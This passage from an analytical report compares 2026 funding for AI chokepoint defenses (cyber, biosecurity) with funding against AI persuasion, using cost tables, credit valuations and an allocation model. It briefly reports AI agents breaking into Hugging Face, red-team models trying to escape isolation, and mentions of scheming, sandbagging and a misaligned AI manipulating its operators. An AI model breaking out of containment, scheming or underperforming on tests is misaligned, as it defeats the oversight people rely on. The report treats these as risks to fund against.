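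| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Counter-influence | Unknown | Down; reduction and merger announced August 2025 |
| CISA, misinformation work | Counter-influence | Under $2M a year | Down; staff put on leave February 2025 |
| CISA, election security | Mostly cyber hardening and physical security | $39.61M, fiscal 2026 | Kept by Congress; none had reached the threat-warning center by September 2026, according to two lawmakers |
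| NSF, misinformation grants | Research | $7.5M to $30M taken back in the first wave; earlier awards roughly $29M a year | Down from April 2025 |
| Public broadcasting | Journalism and general programming, wide count | About $1.1B over two years | Down; money taken back in 2025 |
| **European Union** | Mixed | Not estimated | New plan in November 2025; change in spending not estimated |
| **France**, VIGINUM | Counter-influence | Not estimated | Not estimated |
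| **Sweden**, Psychological Defence Agency | Counter-influence and public education | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| **United Kingdom**, National Security Online Information Team | Counter-influence | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| **Taiwan**, Investigation Bureau research center | Counter-influence | Not estimated | New center in 2024; change in spending not estimated |

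## What AI developers and platforms spend

AI developers publish almost no safety budgets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closest in 2026, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Neither figure lists safety spending separately. Guessing safety's share would be misleading, as it would be for CISA, because 1 percent of total operating expenses is $127 million, about 23 times the cash that Anthropic announced for open-source security groups in the first half of 2026.

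### Substitutes for a budget

Announced cash is the best available substitute, because the recipient can confirm it. For example, the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same amounts for two of Anthropic's donations as Anthropic does. Donated credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models, are less reliable because companies quote them at list price and recipients may never use them all.

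Staff numbers would be useful if companies broke them down by subject. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but that total doesn't show how many of them work on manipulation or on biological misuse. If one such employee costs $500,000 a year in pay, equipment and overhead, a team of 20 would cost $10 million a year. A team that few outsiders have heard of could therefore cost more than a well-publicized grant program.

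Published evaluations show that someone did the work, but not what it cost. Safety frameworks, which are companies' own rules for testing dangerous capabilities, are the weakest evidence of spending. They show which dangers a company has promised to look for, but a company can keep that promise with a large or small team.

### Credits and cash for cyber defense

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program started with $1 million for defensive projects, paid as credits, direct funding or equivalents, according to *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing on an effective altruism site. One suggested subject was detecting social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or other access. A grant for that work would spend cyber hardening money on resistance to persuasion.

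In February 2026, OpenAI committed another $10 million in credits. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invites applications from teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Anthropic has promised much more, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. As part of the project, Anthropic gave a group of companies and software organizations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally because of its hacking skills. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.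 By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Three smaller commitments bring the totals higher:

- In January, Anthropic promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security, as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, reports. Some of that money will support the foundation's general work.
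- In August it announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).
- In September it offered state and local governments up to $15 million in credits, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*.

The two companies' 2026 commitments total up to $160 million in credits and $5.5 million in cash, a ratio of 29 to 1. Nearly all of it is for cyber hardening. The credits qualify for the narrow count because both companies were responding to what AI models can do to networks, and Anthropic warns of severe consequences for public safety and national security.

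The companies have commercial reasons too. Once the Glasswing credits run out, participants pay list price for Mythos Preview, and a security team that has built its routine around one company's model is likely to keep using it.

### Why $10 million in credits is not $10 million in cash

Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. Its computing and infrastructure expenses equaled 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Since Anthropic also needs computing to train new models, serving customers presumably took less than 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (The Decoder, 2025) reported an earlier forecast that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after server costs, would be 50 percent for 2025 and as high as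 77 percent by 2028.

On those figures, $10 million in credits costs between $2.3 million and $5.5 million to provide. The range is rough because it applies Anthropic's average costs to every model and, for OpenAI's grants, to another company. It could also be too low when chips are scarce, since donated scans might displace paying customers and the company would then give up as much as the full $10 million in sales.

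Credits are also worth less to the recipient, because they can't pay salaries. Suppose an open-source foundation receives $10 million in credits for Mythos Preview, which lists at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written (a token is a short piece of text). A scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $375, so the foundation can run about 26,700 scans. If one scan in ten finds a serious flaw, the foundation will have about 2,670 flaws to fix. If an engineer paid $800 a day needs two days to confirm and fix each one, the repairs will cost $4.3 million that the foundation doesn't have.

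With $10 million in cash, the foundation could pay for about 18,700 scans and fix all 1,870 flaws they found. This would leave the software safer than the credits would, even though the foundation could find more flaws with the credits.

The scan and repair figures are invented, but the shortage of labor is real. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that repair remains a bottleneck, especially for operators of critical infrastructure (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*). AI can draft a patch, but Anthropic's security product requires a person to review and approve each one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, as it launched a broader program that sends engineers to infrastructure operators.

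The state and local program has the same limitation. A small government can apply for up to $100,000 in credits, more than the roughly $80,000 that CISA appears to save by canceling one penetration test. But the test comes with experts who carry it out, while a town that wins credits gets training and some support from Anthropic and still has to find someone to repair its water system's software.

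For a fair count, credits should be listed in their own column. An analyst who needs a single number could value the $160 million at between $37 million and $88 million, assuming recipients use all of it. The same discount should apply to credits on the other side of the comparison, such as the computing credits in FIRE's $1 million program.

### Biological safeguards and model security

Some of the companies' most important chokepoint spending never appears as a grant. To block biological misuse, a developer typically runs a classifier, a second AI system that reads requests and replies and stops the exchange if it recognizes, say, instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer pays for the extra computing and for biologists to test the system, and loses business when the classifier blocks a legitimate researcher. Anthropic's share prospectus mentions guardrails and trusted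 access programs of this kind, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), but outsiders have no figure for their cost.

Protecting a model's parameters from theft is cyber hardening. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI, while developing its Astra model, strengthened the protection and encryption of the parameter files and restricted access to networks and tools. A company would protect such valuable property even if it did not fear catastrophe, so the motive is mixed.

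Much of the newer security work guards against developers' own models. After its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems to keep models from reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of isolation and teams of the company's strongest models that try to break out of them. Containing a model that might misbehave is shared safety spending, and it may be very expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing that the monitored models use, according to the Russian magazine Профиль (2026). That would add $20 million to every $100 million of computing, twice the list price of OpenAI's 2026 cyber credits.

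### The AI Safety Fund

The companies' best-known joint grant program is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, which is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Some of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, rather than from companies.

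Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, five of the projects concern biological threats or cyberattacks, including one that tests whether AI helps people attack industrial control systems. A sixth grant went to SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Tests aimed only at biology or hacking should count toward the chokepoint maximum, since tests aimed only at manipulation count as information resilience. The other grants, such as one to Apollo Research for detecting AI agents that scheme against their operators, are shared safety spending.

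Judging by their titles, none of the 11 funded projects concerns persuasion or manipulation, although the fund had asked for proposals on the related subject of synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates. Few of the more than 100 proposals may have dealt with synthetic content, or the reviewers may have found those that did weak.

The fund is unlikely to correct this, since Manifund reports no new grantees in 2026 and says the fund appears to be winding down. Other company money is going to shared safety work. In September the data company Mercor committed $5 million to safety research. The money can cover researchers' hours, computing and the time of Mercor's own experts. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at Nvidia's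 valuation, which calls for the same caution as the value of donated credits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million that doesn't publish each backer's share.

### Work against manipulation

Staff time is probably the developers' largest expense in countering manipulation. OpenAI's investigators look for accounts that use its models to run covert influence campaigns, then close the accounts and describe some of the cases in public threat reports. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scams and cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports. The same investigator might track a hacking group one week and fake commenters the next, so even a published headcount would have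 to be divided between the two kinds of work.

At the assumed cost of $500,000 per person, four companies with five people each countering influence campaigns would spend $10 million a year. With 40 people each, they would spend $80 million. Public information doesn't rule out either figure, and the $70 million difference is much larger than the total of all the grants against manipulation that these companies have announced.

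It is hard to estimate what developers spend from the evaluations they publish. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Anthropic followed in November with a test of whether a model argues one political side more willingly, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same help from opposing positions. If each of the 2,700 answers were 1,000 tokens long, generating them would cost about $340 even at Mythos Preview's list price. Most of the expense is the staff who design the test and check the grading. Such tests can show that a model favors one party by default, but they aren't designed to measure whether it could persuade an engineer to hand over a password.

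Content provenance tools help people find out where a picture or recording came from. Software that follows the C2PA standard attaches a signed record of a file's origin, while Google's SynthID hides a signal in the content itself. These tools would help a newsroom identify a fake video of a minister but, like the video detector the NSF funded, do little about a chatbot's misleading advice. Google, OpenAI and others build provenance tools into their products, so the cost is hard to separate from that of ordinary engineering.

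The grants are small and fairly old. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public deliberate over how AI should behave. These count only toward the maximum for information resilience, because their purpose was to govern AI rather than help people resist manipulation. The $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which OpenAI and Microsoft announced in 2024 for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, fits the category better. The two programs total $3 million. That excludes the OpenAI Foundation's grants, which are separate, and Anthropic's $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on the economy and society, which isn't a defense against manipulation.

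Part of the imbalance has a technical explanation. Anthropic can let a customer's security tool run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch, which is much safer than giving the customer direct access to a model that can write attacks. Persuasion has no equivalent arrangement, because the persuasive message itself does the harm. A developer that wants to spend $100 million on persuasion defenses can't just give others access to its best model and expect them to find and fix the problem.

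### Whether safety frameworks cover persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. Its most serious level, Critical, was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. That is close to how people who worry about AI takeover imagine an AI using persuasion.

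Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its list of research categories, which covers dangers that don't yet meet the standard for tracking, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, also omits persuasion. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

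OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its definition of a severe harm. Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but doesn't think that excuses the developer. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. A tracked category commits the company to measure a capability and have safeguards ready before the capability becomes dangerous, while an investigation of misuse usually begins after someone has started a campaign.

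This doesn't prove that OpenAI now spends less on persuasion. It may have kept its investigators and either kept the evaluation staff or moved them to other work. Its rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, have since received more attention. In the October 2026 update, OpenAI lists honesty and human agency among five core values and asks models to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

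In August 2026, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the high-risk areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 16 months after OpenAI removed it. The category could return, since OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches it, the company must review the evidence that it has reduced the danger to a manageable level. Version 3.1 of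 the framework, from April 2026, adds lower warning levels in certain domains so that staff can catch less extreme risks earlier.

DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers people who misuse a model. A misaligned model that manipulated its own operators would fall under a different part of the framework, on AI that resists direction or shutdown. Spending on the manipulation threshold counts as information resilience, but spending on misalignment is shared between information resilience and chokepoint defenses, so the framework's full cost would overstate Google's budget against persuasion.

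The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying the capability wasn't well enough understood. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2024 wording explains its thinking at the time but is not a reliable guide to what the company must test today.

### Platforms and fact-checking

Social media companies have spent money countering false information for much longer than AI developers have. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it spent more than $100 million on fact-checking between 2016 and 2022, or roughly $17 million a year. In January 2025 it announced it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X does with Community Notes. That month Google told the European Union it wouldn't build fact-checks into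 search results or YouTube. TikTok tested user notes in the United States but kept its fact-checkers.

Spending may have fallen more than protection has. Meta paid its fact-checkers, whereas volunteers write the notes, so the budget would shrink even if the notes worked just as well. But volunteers have no duty to check a falsehood that is important and dull, and a note does little good if it appears after the post has spread.

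Fact-checking is also separate from the search for covert campaigns. Meta's investigators published a report on influence networks from China, Iran and Romania in May 2025, four months after the fact-checking announcement, so not every change at Meta is a retreat from counter-influence work.

All of this spending belongs in the wide count, because the platforms were responding to elections, public health rumors and political pressure. Meta, Google and X's parent company now also offer chatbots, and any defense in those chatbots depends on how the companies train and test their models.

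### The figures by program

List prices for credits are not comparable with cash, and the unknown staff costs could exceed every published amount on either side.

| Program | Amount | Form | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint defense** | | | |
| OpenAI, cyber grants, 2026 | $10M | Credits | Cyber hardening |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing, 2026 | Up to $100M | Credits | Cyber hardening |
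| | $4M | Cash | Cyber hardening |
| Anthropic, open-source fund, 2026 | $35M | Credits | Cyber hardening |
| Anthropic, state and local governments, 2026 | Up to $15M | Credits | Cyber hardening |
| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation, from 2026 | $1.5M over two years | Cash | Maximum only; part is general support |
| Biological safeguards and model-weight security | Unknown | Staff and computing | Chokepoint, mixed motives |
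| **Mostly shared safety spending** | | | |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10M | Grants, partly philanthropic | Some biology and cyber tests count toward the chokepoint maximum |
| Mercor, 2026 | $5M | Cash and services | Shared |
| Nvidia, from 2026 | $250M over five years | Computing, at Nvidia's valuation | Shared |
| **Information resilience** | | | |
| OpenAI, public deliberation, 2023 | $1M | Grants | Maximum only |
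| OpenAI and Microsoft, Societal Resilience Fund, 2024 | $2M | Grants | Wide count |
| Threat investigators, evaluations and provenance | Unknown | Mostly staff | Information resilience, after removing cyber and fraud work |
| Meta, fact-checking, 2016 to 2022 | Over $100M | Program support | Wide count; US partnerships since ended |

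## Adding up the counts and testing the result

With generous estimates for both sides, chokepoint defense gets about 4 times as much money as information resilience in the narrow count and 9 times as much in the wide count. The wide result holds in every test below, mainly because of CISA's budget. The narrow result depends on how an analyst values AI developers' promises of free or subsidized computing, and on how a few foundations divide money they haven't itemized.

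### One ratio worked through

Coefficient Giving had committed at least $150 million to biosecurity in 2026 by early September. It had once planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on its call for forecasting and reasoning tools. By these figures, biosecurity appears to get about 15 to 19 times as much.

That ratio is too high if most of the biosecurity money goes to work other than chokepoint defenses, as Coefficient's published plan suggests. If a tenth of the money, $15 million, paid for synthesis screening, the ratio would be between 1.5 and 1.9. If less than 5 percent did, the reasoning tools would have received more money than screening.

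But the ratio could also be too low, because Coefficient Giving said after the deadline that it would fund fewer projects than announced. If it awarded half the planned sum, the original ratio would double to between 30 and 38. If only half of those awards went to sound reasoning, and the analyst left out pure forecasting, the ratio would double again to between 60 and 75.

Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, and a critic who welcomed the Forecasting Fund's closure expects these to total at least $5 million in 2026. Adding $5 million to a half-sized call gives $9 million to $10 million, which brings the ratio back down to between 15 and 17. Counting only a tenth of the biosecurity money lowers it to between 1.5 and 1.7.

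The same two announcements are therefore consistent with almost any ratio from below 1 to 75. The biggest unknown is how much of the biosecurity money pays for screening, so that is the first thing to ask Coefficient.

### The combined table

The total for developers' spending also has to include one pledge on top of the $160 million in cyber credits from smaller programs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, along with training and technical support, for organizations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. OpenAI wants them to use it within six months. This is cyber hardening, but little of it is cash. Valued at 23 to 55 cents on the dollar, like the other credits, it would cost OpenAI $230 million to $550 million.

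The table covers commitments for 2026, with some 2025 grants used where nobody has sorted the 2026 grants by kind of work. When a funder gives a single total for several kinds of work, the whole total counts toward the maximum for each kind the funder names, so some money appears in more than one maximum.

| Source of money | Chokepoint defense | Information resilience | Shared safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
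| **Narrow count** | | | |
| Philanthropists | $3.5M to $294M | $0.1M to $245M | $308M to $1.85B |
| Governments | $0 to $90M | $0 to $8M | $85M to $106M |
| Developers | $271M to $644M | $0 announced | $13M to $63M |
| **Total** | **$275M to $1.03B** | **$0.1M to $253M** | **$406M to $2.02B** |
| **Wide count** | | | |
| Philanthropists | $3.5M to $294M | $1.4M to $346M | $308M to $1.85B |
| Governments | $2.4B to $2.7B | $0 to $39M | $85M to $106M |
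| Developers | $271M to $644M | $0 to $17M | $13M to $63M |
| **Total** | **$2.7B to $3.6B** | **$1.4M to $402M** | **$406M to $2.02B** |

Most of the uncertainty about philanthropy comes from four totals that the funders haven't broken down. Two of them, Coefficient's biosecurity grants and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience, make up $280 million of the chokepoint maximum. The information maximum includes that same $130 million, because one of its subjects is AI's effect on young people, and Macroscopic's $100 million, because that funder supports "reason and democracy". The wide count adds $100 million a year from Humanity AI. The true figures are probably much lower. For example, SecureBio has announced a $17.2 million OpenAI Foundation grant for detecting outbreaks, a grant that belongs on neither side.

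The wide minimum for information resilience includes some very small grants. Ford Foundation's *Disinformation Index Inc* (2025) records $300,000 for the Global Disinformation Index, partly to improve the integrity of civic information in AI models.

The government figures for the two kinds of defense are almost entirely American, because the budgets of the European and Taiwanese counter-influence bodies are missing. The narrow maximum for information resilience assumes that a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget pays for research on persuasion. The wide maximum adds $31 million by assuming that the NSF's misinformation grants and CISA's misinformation work continue at their old rates, which is generous because both have shrunk.

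The wide chokepoint minimum leaves out CISA's work unrelated to networks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the proposed budget would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, which implies about 3,730 now. About 300 of those are for work unrelated to networks. If spending is proportional to positions, that work accounts for about 8 percent of the budget, leaving $2.4 billion.

Some money in the shared column passes through two institutions. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created. The table lists OpenAI's $7.5 million under developers. Adding the whole fund to the institute's budget would double-count that donation and any money the institute itself put in.

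The table leaves out developers' unpublished staff costs. An analyst who added as much as $80 million for investigators of influence campaigns would also have to add the costs of biological safeguards and protecting model parameters to the chokepoint side, and those costs could easily be higher.

### Testing the ratio

The tests compare maximums with maximums. Comparing minimums would give a narrow ratio of 2,750 to 1, but that only reflects how small a single $100,000 grant is.

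| Version | Narrow ratio | Wide ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximums from the combined table | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Leave out the four totals without a breakdown | 33 to 1 | 47 to 1 |
| Leave out credits and subsidized access | 1.5 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Split shared spending evenly | 1.6 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Give all shared spending to information | 1 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Add general support for journalism | Does not apply | 6.6 to 1 |
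| Add US civilian agencies' own cybersecurity | Does not apply | 33 to 1 |
| Add both | Does not apply | 24 to 1 |
| Replace commitments with estimated payments | 2.5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Splitting shared spending evenly brings the ratio closer to 1 but can't reverse it, since both sides gain the same amount. To reverse the narrow result, an analyst would have to assign about 70 percent of shared spending to information resilience, which is hard to defend. One argument for a large share is that a model trained to be honest manipulates fewer people, but the same training should also make it less likely to hack or help build weapons.

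**Journalism.** Press Forward's pledges average $100 million a year. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, with local journalism as one of three priorities. The test counts the full $50 million, although the grants also support legal aid groups and dance companies. Adding back the roughly $550 million a year that Congress cut from public broadcasting would lower the wide ratio to 3.3 to 1. Adding European public broadcasters might reverse the ratio, but a fair count would then also include European cyber agencies.

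**Ordinary cybersecurity.** GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) puts the request for US civilian agencies at $12.2 billion. The test replaces CISA's budget with this figure, which presumably includes it. Adding what companies spend on their own networks would raise the ratio further but make it an even worse measure of preparation for an AI catastrophe.

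**Payments.** This test is the weakest because no funder publishes its payments by type of defense. The OpenAI Foundation had paid out about a quarter of its 2026 commitments by September, and the test applies that rate to every philanthropist. It counts government budgets as fully paid and counts credits only once someone uses them. The narrow ratio falls because the credits are no longer counted, while the wide ratio rises because philanthropic commitments shrink and government budgets don't.

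Philanthropic payments can lag far behind commitments even when grants go to plan. Coefficient Giving, for example, will spread its recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. Tax records are too old to help much in measuring current spending. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024, the latest year with public tax data at the time. A comparison based on that year would miss nearly all of its current program.

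The government ratio also depends on the date. In late 2024 the State Department's center, the NSF's misinformation grants and CISA's misinformation work together cost about $92 million a year. CISA's fiscal 2025 budget was 31 times that. Its 2026 budget is at least 84 times what remains of that spending, even though CISA's budget has also been cut. Counting the FBI task force and the intelligence center would lower the first ratio, but their budgets are unknown.

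### Which results depend on one choice

In the wide count, chokepoint defense leads in every version tested. Most of that lead comes from one agency, CISA, which supplies about 70 percent of the chokepoint maximum. Without CISA, chokepoint defense would lead by 2.6 to 1, and without the developers' credits as well, the two sides would be about equal. The wide result therefore deserves little weight if CISA's ordinary work would do little against a capable AI.

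The narrow lead is less secure. If we leave out the philanthropic totals without a breakdown and the developers' credits, chokepoint defense has about $110 million and information resilience about $23 million. But $90 million of the chokepoint money is for export enforcement, which counts only if protecting national security from a rival's advanced AI qualifies as preventing a catastrophe. Without it, chokepoint defense has $20 million, slightly less than information resilience.

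Two narrower findings don't depend on any of these choices. First, shared safety spending is larger than information resilience spending throughout the narrow count, where the minimum for shared safety is $406 million and the maximum for information resilience is $253 million. Second, very little published money is aimed directly at AI manipulation. Without the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic, the narrow count's maximum for information resilience is about $23 million, a third of Epoch AI's grant, and much of that is for forecasting and general reasoning. Unpublished staff work at the developers could change the second finding.

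### Earlier counts

No earlier published count appears to compare chokepoint defense with information resilience. Two come fairly close, but they sort the money differently.

Manifund sorts funding by funder, to help people find money or decide where to give it. Its totals show who is spending but not which defense the money pays for, and some are rough estimates. In an earlier edition of its digest, Manifund estimated that Longview Philanthropy would give $350 million in 2026, based on doubling a half-year figure. In a later edition, the figure is $200 million. The $150 million difference is larger than the combined funding of all the information resilience programs in the narrow count whose amounts are known.

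The ranges used here are modeled on the minimums and maximums in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Its midpoints work well for AI, where few grants are doubtful. For information resilience, the midpoint would be $1.55 million, which would look like an estimate but mostly reflect the decision to count half of every doubtful grant. The post instead puts memetics and forecasting in a category called "Various", with causes such as fertility and longevity research.

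## Deciding whether persuasion defenses are underfunded

A funder should move money toward whichever defense removes more risk with the next dollar, until the marginal returns are equal. Persuasion's share of the risk therefore doesn't determine its share of the budget. If a defense's first dollar would remove less risk than the last dollar of a budget spent entirely on the other, it should get nothing.

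### A worked example

Take 100 points of risk, with 75 on the routes that chokepoint defenses guard and 25 on the persuasion route. Assume that the risk left on a route after spending x is:

r × exp(−x/c)

Here r is the risk before any spending, and c is the cost of cutting it to about 37 percent of that level. Spending c again cuts the remaining risk to about 37 percent of its new level, so each dollar reduces risk slightly less than the one before. In this example, c is $100 million for chokepoints and $400 million for persuasion, which has few narrow points to defend. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

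The marginal return is the remaining risk divided by c. At the start, $1 million removes 0.75 points through chokepoint defenses (75/100) but only 0.0625 points through persuasion defenses (25/400), a twelfth as much. All the money should therefore go to chokepoints until their marginal return has fallen to a twelfth of its starting value. That happens when exp(−x/100) = 1/12, so x = 100 × ln 12, or about $248 million. In general, if route 1 has the higher starting return, the threshold is:

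c₁ × ln[(r₁/c₁) / (r₂/c₂)]

Chokepoints get all the money up to a threshold of $248 million, so persuasion gets nothing from a $200 million budget. With a $500 million budget, the money above the threshold is split to keep the two marginal returns equal. This requires the remaining risk on both routes to fall by the same percentage, which takes four times as much money for persuasion as for chokepoints. Persuasion therefore gets 80 cents of each dollar above the threshold, or about $201 million in total, which is 40 percent of the budget.

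Giving persuasion 25 percent of the money because it has 25 percent of the risk would be a mistake with either budget. With $200 million, persuasion would get too much, leaving 38.8 points of risk instead of the 35.2 left by the best split. With $500 million, it would get too little, leaving 20.1 points instead of 18.9. A proportional split is best only at a budget of about $361 million.

Governments sometimes divide money by formula. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes how Congress guaranteed each US state 0.75 percent of certain terrorism preparedness grants, which committed about 40 percent of the money regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county had received equipment it wouldn't use but Seattle needed.

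The answer also changes with c for persuasion, even if everything else stays the same:

| c for persuasion | Chokepoint spending before persuasion gets any | Persuasion's part of $200M | Persuasion's part of $500M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25M | $0 | $46M (23%) | $106M (21%) |
| $100M | $110M | $45M (23%) | $195M (39%) |
| $200M | $179M | $14M (7%) | $214M (43%) |
| $400M | $248M | $0 | $201M (40%) |
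| $800M | $318M | $0 | $162M (32%) |
| $1.6B | $387M | $0 | $106M (21%) |

Persuasion gets 21 percent of the larger budget whether c is $25 million or $1.6 billion. At $25 million, the problem is so cheap to fix that it soon needs no more money, and at $1.6 billion, the money achieves too little. Evidence that a persuasion defense works very well is therefore a reason to fund it early, but not necessarily to spend a lot on it.

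The proportional rule can still hold if returns follow a different curve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in a field with many unrelated problems, benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the money spent, so each doubling of the budget buys about the same amount of progress. The first dollars achieve so much that every route gets some money, however small the budget. If each doubling removes three times as much risk at chokepoints as on the persuasion route, the best split is 75 to 25 at any budget. But Cotton-Barratt warns that the theory doesn't hold at the very start of a field, where returns may be even higher than the curve predicts, and most work against AI persuasion is still at that stage.

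Whichever curve a funder prefers, x has to include everyone else's spending. Suppose persuasion defenses already receive $23 million, the rough maximum for programs with known amounts. With the example's figures, the next dollar should go to chokepoint defenses if they receive less than about $254 million, and otherwise to persuasion defenses. Chokepoint defenses receive about $110 million, excluding unsorted grants and developers' credits. Counting the credits, even at a steep discount, raises the total above $254 million. Where a funder's next dollar should go could therefore depend on how much protection those credits actually provide.

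### What the example leaves out

In the example, each route's risk is fixed, but an attacker who meets a strong defense may try another route. Bier modeled a defender guarding two sites and an attacker who sees the defenses before choosing a target. As in the example, a tight budget can leave the less valuable site undefended. But every improvement at one site makes an attack on the other more likely. Making one site extremely secure may even do harm by pushing attackers toward a site whose loss would be worse.

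The classic evidence comes from airports. Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which covers international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, found that metal detectors reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and other hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations. Hsu and Apel's *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015) studied groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were installed. The results were more complicated, with some attacks shifting and some protection spreading. Hsu and Apel note that crime prevention often reduces crime in places it wasn't meant to protect.

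Whether attackers would switch to persuasion depends on who they are. A misaligned AI that wants power might try persuading officials if it couldn't get DNA, whereas a terrorist who wants an epidemic still needs the DNA.

A funder who expects attackers to switch freely between routes could instead minimize the maximum risk. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, a paper on counterterrorism budgets, recommends this rule on the assumption that terrorists will see large defenses and react to them. If the 75 and 25 in the example are the expected harm when an attacker chooses each route, the first $110 million goes to chokepoints, which lowers their figure to 25. After that, persuasion gets 80 cents of each dollar, so a $200 million budget gives it $72 million instead of nothing.

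Some defenses also work against several routes of attack. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, treats border defense and intelligence as a separate case because, if they succeed, they protect every site. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, show how much that flexibility can help when an attacker needs only one successful attack. In their main example, the defender has a specialist resource that works only against the first type of attack. The defender also has a general resource that works fully against the second type and 80 percent as well against the first.

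Suppose the attacker has three units for the first type and one for the second, and the defender has one specialist unit and three general ones. Their formulas give the defender about a 25 percent chance of success, compared with 15 percent if the general resource worked only against the second type. The advantage is largest when specialist resources are scarce.

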